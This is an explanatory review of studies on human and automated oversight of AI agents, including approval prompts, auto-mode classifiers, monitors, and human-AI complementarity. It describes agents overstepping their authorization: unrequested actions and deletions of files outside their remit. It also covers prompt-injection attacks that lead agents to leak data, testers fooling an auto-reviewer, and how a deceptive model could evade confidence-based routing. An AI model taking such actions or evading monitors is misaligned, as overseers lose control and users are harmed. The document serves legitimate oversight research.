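In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

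With a short conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth version organized the same facts around the action's consequence, and participants approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could have been due to chance. Participants took a median of 33 seconds to judge the fullest prompt, compared with 16 for the shortest, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

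A company could therefore raise its human baseline considerably by redesigning the prompt, though this would take more time. Comparing a classifier with human review using the worst prompt in use would be another comparison against a weak baseline.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, but the rate ranged widely. Only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused a public post announcing that the user was away. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a person can welcome a helpful call they didn't request. Yan counted an action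 as overreach if the task didn't require it, and a different standard would change the miss rate.

In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven bad ones. Users made the final decision on those ten. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions and let the rest go ahead.

| Reviewers | What they faced | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One blatant command in a coding session | 13.6% |
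| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Six unsafe requests among 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Six unsafe requests among 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approving every action | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 59.6% |

Bad requests made up 50% of the decisions in one of these studies and 39% in another, and reviewing was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do, and saw a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. People who have just seen a bad request have good reason to check the next one carefully. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the gap, but a company that wants to know its own reviewers' real miss rate should plant bad cases about as rarely as they occur in practice. Each session then yields at most one observation, so the test needs many participants. Anthropic needed more than a thousand.

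People notice even less when nobody has asked them to watch for trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, with help from an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted commands measure what reviewers catch, but not how much harm reaches real projects. To measure that harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A grade of 7 or above covers damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested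 occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison's great strength is that it measures auto mode against what users really did. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's March post had advised against using auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval, so those sessions would have contained more serious accidents even if the two checks were equally good.

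The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and that all serious harm occurs in flagged ones. Then serious harm occurs in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Nothing suggests that the true flagging rates differ this much, but Anthropic didn't publish them. It also didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance.

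Counting problems per session is probably biased against auto mode, because its sessions tend to involve longer stretches of unsupervised work, which leave more time for something to go wrong.

A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning willing developers to one mode or the other and counting cases of serious harm in all their sessions. Until someone runs one, the session data only weakly support the tester study.

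### The same people reject 39% of plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of requests to run a command or take another single action. A general unwillingness to review therefore does not explain why people click through command prompts.

Rejecting a plan is different from catching a dangerous action. Most people who send a plan back presumably want a different feature or a simpler design, and nobody has measured how many hazards they notice. Plans also arrive less often than command prompts and are more likely to need changing. Still, a rejection rate of 39% probably means that people are reading the plans.

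What reviewers see may matter as much as how often they are asked to review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative thing to review. A plan, by contrast, tells the developer what the agent is trying to do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people working with a coding agent readily identified faulty code when a test visibly failed, but often missed faults that produced no such signal, while remaining confident in their judgment. A dangerous command awaiting approval gives the reviewer no such signal either, because nothing has failed yet.

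A fair alternative to compare with a command classifier might therefore be to have the developer review the agent's plan, with few or no approval prompts afterwards. This would take the developer a few minutes per task. The published comparisons don't include it.

### OpenAI's choice of comparison

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but has no access to the internet. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. In its documentation, OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

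Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, evaluated auto-review against two references. To assess its convenience for users, they compared it with manual approval. In their illustration from internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the denied cases, which left three interruptions.

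To test safety, they compared Auto-review's decisions with the correct answers on artificial test cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions. They did not report how many of the same cases a person would have caught. They argue that frequent prompts drive users to switch off the sandbox or approve things they don't understand, which is plausible and fits Anthropic's data. But their figures show only that Auto-review stops many actions that would go ahead with no check, and that it interrupts people far less than manual approval. The claim that it is also safer than manual approval remains an inference. Anthropic's 13.6% can't be used for this comparison because it comes from a different set of commands.

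Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, more than the 97% that Anthropic takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two products send different requests for approval, but a good reviewer will also approve nearly all requests when most are harmless.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

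Another test in Anthropic's August post shows why the comparison with no checks is also worth reporting. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack both products with 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a web page or other outside source contained hidden instructions. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With permission checks switched off, the success rates were 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all of Claude's resistance to these attacks came from the models themselves, so auto mode could add almost nothing. More attacks succeeded with Auto-review, but it prevented about two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked.

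The test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly afterwards. Willison (2026), a programmer responding to the August post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but asks for more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

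An independent test of auto mode produced a much worse figure than any of Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Many of the requests were deliberately unclear about scope, and permitted and forbidden targets were placed side by side. The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those that were out of bounds according to an answer key.

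Two differences explain much of the gap between this 81% and Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, whereas these requests concentrate on the boundary of what the user authorized. The 81% also includes edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Of the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't regard it as a contradiction.

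*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that many of these misses were almost impossible to avoid. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer products and found miss rates of 54% for Claude Code, 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% for Codex. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own.

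When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule and submitted the same actions again, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. When they reran the tasks from the start with the rule included, none of the three agents attempted anything out of bounds. Clearer instructions are therefore a simple alternative to a better classifier, although the researchers took their rules from the answer key, and a busy developer may not think of every rule.

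Neither study had people review the actions. Ji and colleagues compared an agent running in auto mode with the same agent running unchecked. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it. On ambiguous requests, a human approver has an advantage over any classifier, because the person who typed the request knows which files they meant. A hired tester would not know, so repeating Anthropic's experiment with these tasks would not measure that advantage. Researchers would need to observe developers working on their own requests and check whether the developers still notice a colleague's file in a list of deletions at the fiftieth prompt.

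According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. For many developers, a new check therefore has to outperform auto mode's classifier.

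## Testing a human and an AI together against the better of the two

A company that installs an automatic check may keep its human reviewers, expecting the two together to catch more than either would alone. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053 than the classifier alone. Comparing the pair only with the testers would have shown a large improvement, but not that the classifier alone stopped almost as many commands as the pair.

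### Two baselines for one pair

Let H be the accuracy of people working alone, A the accuracy of the AI alone, and T the accuracy of the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two measures:

human augmentation = T − H

human-AI synergy = T − max(H, A)

If people are better than the AI at a task, the two measures are identical. If the AI is better, augmentation is larger and can be positive even when the person contributes nothing. For example, if the person accepts every AI recommendation, T = A, which is higher than H but no higher than the AI scores alone.

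Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people who saw the AI's predictions were 69% accurate. Seeing the predictions made people 14 points more accurate, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, the pair did better than either alone, with 90% accuracy compared with 81% for people and 73% for the AI.

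Synergy is the right test when the AI could do the job unsupervised. Augmentation is more appropriate when law, ethics or distrust rules that out, however accurate the AI is.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

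The human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The effect depended heavily on who was better at the task. Adding the AI helped when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Those people still did far better with the AI than without it (g = 0.74). In over 95% of the pairs, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor at judging when to overrule it. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it.

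Pairs also did worse than the better party on tasks like choosing between options (g = −0.27), which is what a reviewer does when approving or refusing an action. On tasks like creating text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

The experiments differed so much that neither average is a good guide to how a particular pair will perform. Statistical tests also suggested that studies are more likely to be published when the pair beats the human, so 0.64 may be too high. The tests found no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better party. But that comparison slightly understates how well the pair does, because researchers identify the better party from the same noisy data, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate.

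Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative models, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep a meta-analysis up to date, covers more recent studies of generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. In those studies, pairs again did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately.

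#### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis first posted in December 2025. They argue that people in the experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right.

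Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with average synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to people who haven't had a chance to learn how often the AI is wrong.

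The evidence for this is still weak. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Overseers can learn from feedback only if someone eventually finds out the right answer. A company could provide some feedback by planting cases whose answers it already knows.

### Routing cases by the AI's confidence

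At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way for people to improve on a more accurate AI. The task was fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, which high-quality raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker worked as follows:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
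2. It searched the web and selected quotations bearing on each claim.
3. It explained whether the quotations supported the claims, and rated the sentence.
4. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The most common rating became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence.

The routing rule was to accept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise to use a majority vote of human raters. The raters were online workers with no special training in fact-checking.

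| Method | Accuracy | Compared with human majority vote | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% | −5.5 points | −12.6 points |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | | −7.1 points |
| AI alone | 87.7% | +7.1 points | |
| Routing, unaided raters | 89.3% | +8.7 points | +1.6 points |
| Routing, raters given evidence | 91.3% | +10.7 points | +3.6 points |

A short formula shows where the improvement comes from. Let s be the share of cases that go to people, h the accuracy of people on those cases, and a the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Then

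accuracy with routing = A + s(h − a).

The rule sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people. People were right about 71.3% of them and the AI about 60.5%, so the gain was 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. People did worse on these sentences than on the rest, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. The method therefore needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and people who don't find the same cases hard.

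The formula also gives an upper baseline of only 93.5%, the overall accuracy if people had been right about all 280 sentences. More than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, and under this rule no person would see them. A model that had learned a systematic falsehood, or was trying to deceive its overseers, might well assign high confidence to its wrong verdicts too.

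Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on this particular threshold.

### Why raters did better without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of giving the raters help from the AI fact-checker, each with a separate group, and had another group work unaided. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy.

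On these sentences the AI's verdict was wrong about 40% of the time. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. These raters over-relied on the AI, giving up correct judgments they would have reached by themselves. Raters who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on it, even though the score was always low for these sentences. Raters who saw the verdict alone also did worse when the AI was wrong, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

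Raters who saw only the evidence improved to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0%, slightly above the 61.5% scored without assistance. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who don't see the AI's verdict have to reach their own.

One group saw a case for "accurate" and a case for "inaccurate", much like a one-turn debate. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help even when the AI was right. The raters may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other form of help.

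When several raters saw the evidence and voted, they judged 84.5% of the uncertain sentences correctly, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3% with routing. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round of the study, and people who had taken part before could join the later round with evidence.

A final round compared practised raters with and without help over the same period. Individual raters working alone now judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and routing with their unaided votes reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer measurably changed accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence score reduced it. Practised raters could presumably find good evidence themselves, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. An assistant that looks useful when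 tested with beginners may therefore add nothing for the experienced staff who would use it.

Even in this study, when there was no routing and people rated every sentence, those with AI help did better than those without it but did not outperform the AI alone.

#### Other tasks

Combining human and AI judgments has achieved less elsewhere. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), it added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. Perfect routing between the two could have added at most 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

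In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. They also found that combining these judgments with the AI's was little better than using the better of the two alone. With the forms of AI help they tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Because an overseer's job is to correct those errors, reporting only overall accuracy could make a weaker overseer look like a stronger one.

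A human and an AI together sometimes do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people ordering stock scored 0.534 when advised by a language model that had used the output of a standard ordering algorithm. That was about 10% above the 0.484 scored by the better of two simpler arrangements, in which either a person or the language model worked alone with the algorithm's advice.

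### CriticGPT with and without its human partner

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early AI tool for helping people check AI-written code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to write comments pointing out errors in programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, which made it easier to tell whether a critique had found them.

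Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some started from a blank form and others from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

Reviewers using CriticGPT left fewer serious problems out of their critiques than reviewers working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT by itself. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of reviewers working alone.

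A reviewer can reduce false alarms just by making fewer comments, so a fair test compares the human-AI pair with CriticGPT adjusted to make more or fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues tried several settings, and the pair balanced comprehensiveness against false alarms better than the model alone did at any of them. The pair therefore showed synergy in balancing missed problems against false alarms, but not in finding problems.

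The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly reduced rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, people would find as many bad ones by checking only those as by rereading every answer (0.25 × 24% = 6%), with a quarter of the human work.

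The programs were short and the models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. But reviewers still commonly edit an AI's draft, as they did in the study, and it is still easy to leave out the comparison with the unedited draft.

### Confirmation bias in human evaluators

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people chatting with a model did better than either people alone or the model alone, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and proposed that people did better on the exam questions simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone even if nobody detects a mistake in the model's reasoning, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything its overseers know.

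The transcripts offer some evidence that participants were deferring to the model. Those who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with it (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered wrongly), and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove they were deferring. The reading questions showed no such pattern.

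Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or the invented language Lojban. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning GPT-3.5, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Questioning the model raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but accepting its answer every time would have raised it by 20.

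Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, which is some evidence that reading both sides makes people defer less to the model. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model's. The other half scored 69%, significantly lower than the model.

In the main study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Recchia and colleagues found that final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time,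 so participants were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone, even after roughly 16 hours of research each.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for its right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. Many participants treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding a contradiction would often have required legal or medical knowledge that participants lacked. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

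This problem differs from the approval fatigue of developers who click through prompts, because these participants had plenty of time and used it. Specialists might do much better. Still, the result supports Recchia and colleagues' recommendation that tests of oversight methods include open consultancy as a baseline. In practice, an evaluator will usually have seen the AI's answer, or be able to guess it, before starting to check.

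### Two radiologists as the comparator

In Sweden's standard procedure for breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, so the baseline is a pair of people rather than one person or an AI alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

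Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure (p = 0.031). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A reduction that large could give a hospital reason to switch even if accuracy had stayed the same.

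The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93, making the AI group's rate per woman screened 12% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the AI procedure was not worse by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded.

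The detection rate can also rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. About two thirds of the rise in the detection rate from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Some of those additional cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

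Another Swedish study, summarized in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI and with AI alone. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. A hospital that now has two radiologists read each scan needs the first two figures to decide whether to replace one of them with AI. To decide whether to replace both, it also needs to know that AI alone found 15 fewer cancers than one radiologist plus AI.

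Adding the AI alone as a third comparison can change the conclusion. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. From the first two scores, a hospital might have concluded that GPT-4 was little help in diagnosis, when the doctors had apparently not used most of what it could offer.

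## Counting false alarms, misses and running costs

Most of the studies above score people and AI systems by accuracy, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Accuracy is a poor measure for a monitor that checks an AI agent's live actions, because nearly all of those actions are harmless. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Anyone choosing between two monitors has to count misses and false alarms separately, then decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional dangerous action caught.

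### The price of one more catch

Claude Code's auto mode classifier is a convenient example because it works in two stages. The first is a quick pass with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and the second reasons more slowly about whatever the first flags. According to error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

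Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous (an invented base rate).

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1.1% | 17% |

The first stage alone catches 1.04 more dangerous actions and raises 809 more false alarms, or roughly 780 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

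The two-stage version makes eight catches, with about five false alarms for each. The first stage alone makes a ninth, but nearly all of its false alarms are ones the two-stage version avoids. Averaged over all nine catches, the first stage raises about 91 false alarms per catch, which may sound bearable but hides how many extra false alarms come with the ninth.

### Where the choice flips

Let b be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Call the first stage's miss and false-alarm rates m₁ and f₁, and those of the full pipeline m₂ and f₂. Leaving aside the cost of running the second stage, the first stage alone is the better choice when

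M / F > [(1 − b) / b] × [(f₁ − f₂) / (m₂ − m₁)].

The last fraction is 0.081 / 0.104, or about 0.78. The rest depends on how rare dangerous actions are.

| Dangerous actions | False alarms per extra catch | Break-even cost of a miss, at 5 cents a false alarm | Break-even cost of a miss, at $5 a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,800 | $390 | $39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | $39 | $3,900 |
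| 1 in 100 | 77 | $3.90 | $390 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 35 cents | $35 |

If a typical miss costs $1,000 to repair and one action in a thousand is dangerous, using the first stage alone is the better choice when a false alarm costs 5 cents, but not when it costs $5. At $5, it becomes the better choice if more than about 1 in 260 actions are dangerous.

By Anthropic's account, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, which supports the low end of that range. But false alarms would become more disruptive as their number grew. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks a session after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Long sessions using only the first stage would therefore keep reverting to manual approval, which caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the tester study.

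The second stage takes little compute by comparison. In the example, it generates reasoning for fewer than 900 of the 10,000 actions, and it reuses almost all of the text the first stage already processed.

The miss rates are much less certain than the false-alarm rates, which come from 10,000 real actions. With 52 dangerous actions, the gap between 6.6% and 17% amounts to five or six that the first stage flagged and the second let through. The true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 21 percentage points, which would mean between about 400 and 2,500 false alarms per extra catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same 52 actions, so 6.6% is probably too low. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, the miss rates were 1.8% and 5.7%, a smaller gap that implies about 2,100 false alarms per extra catch at the same base rate.

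Both error rates also depend on the workload. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of Ji and colleagues' stress test, gives the counts behind the 81% miss rate. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 forbidden actions (19%) and 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20%). On these deliberately ambiguous requests, it was no more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

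In August 2026, Anthropic reported that changes to the classifier had cut its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. It didn't give a new false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from blocking more of everything. In the same post, Anthropic said that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and offered this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the false-alarm rate published in March, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

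#### Better information instead of a stricter threshold

Making a monitor stricter reduces misses but causes more false alarms, while giving it better information can reduce both. For instance, the text of a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check called Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and reports what changed. If a language model rejects the result, Caper undoes the command.

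Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful script and 102 "safe twins", which had the same request and command but a harmless script. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% or more with six existing systems. Caper blocked one of the twins (1.0%). They found that checks relying on text tended to block both a dangerous command and its twin. Their version of auto mode used a different company's model as the classifier, so its results may not match those of Anthropic's product. One false alarm in 102 is also compatible with a true rate of 5% for Caper. This can't be compared directly with the 0.4% rate of the first-stage classifier's rival, because twins are a harder test than ordinary commands.

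### Why OpenAI's code reviewer stays quiet

OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, reads a proposed code change and comments on possible bugs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they put precision (fewer false alarms) first and accepted a modest loss of recall (more missed bugs), because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that is slow or noisy.

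A reviewer that detects a smaller share of bugs can still find more overall if more developers keep it on. In a made-up example, one reviewer detects 80% of bugs, but half of developers switch it off, so it finds 40% overall. Another detects only 50%, but 90% of developers keep it on, so it finds 45%.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a formula for when a comment is worth making. Let p be the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of having a person check it, and L the further damage done by a false alarm. The expected benefit is

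pS − V − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p > (V + L) / (S + L). Suppose that checking a comment takes $25 of an engineer's time and a false alarm does another $25 of damage. A comment about a $1,000 bug is then worth making if it has a 5% chance of being right, while a comment about a $30 blemish needs a 91% chance. A reviewer should therefore speak up about serious bugs on weak evidence and leave most small matters alone.

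Checking the reviewer's comments can take much more work than it appears to. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described dismissing some comments and finding, after an hour's digging, that they were correct. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also struggled to judge code they hadn't written.

When the reviewer's verdicts are used as a training signal instead, no developer has to read them, so false alarms matter less. Trębacz and colleagues therefore prefer a more sensitive reviewer for training, and they warn against using the same reviewer for both purposes.

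As with Caper, more information reduced both kinds of error. The model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole code repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

#### Evidence from use inside OpenAI

The reviewer checks every code change submitted to OpenAI's internal repositories. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version, and 46% of those comments lead to an edit, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. More than 80% of user reactions to its comments are positive.

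These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but 52.7% isn't the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or accept a wrong one because Codex can make the edit in seconds. None of the figures measures what the reviewer misses. The closest evidence is a report by Trębacz and colleagues that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. They give no numbers or control group, and better coding models could have produced the same trend.

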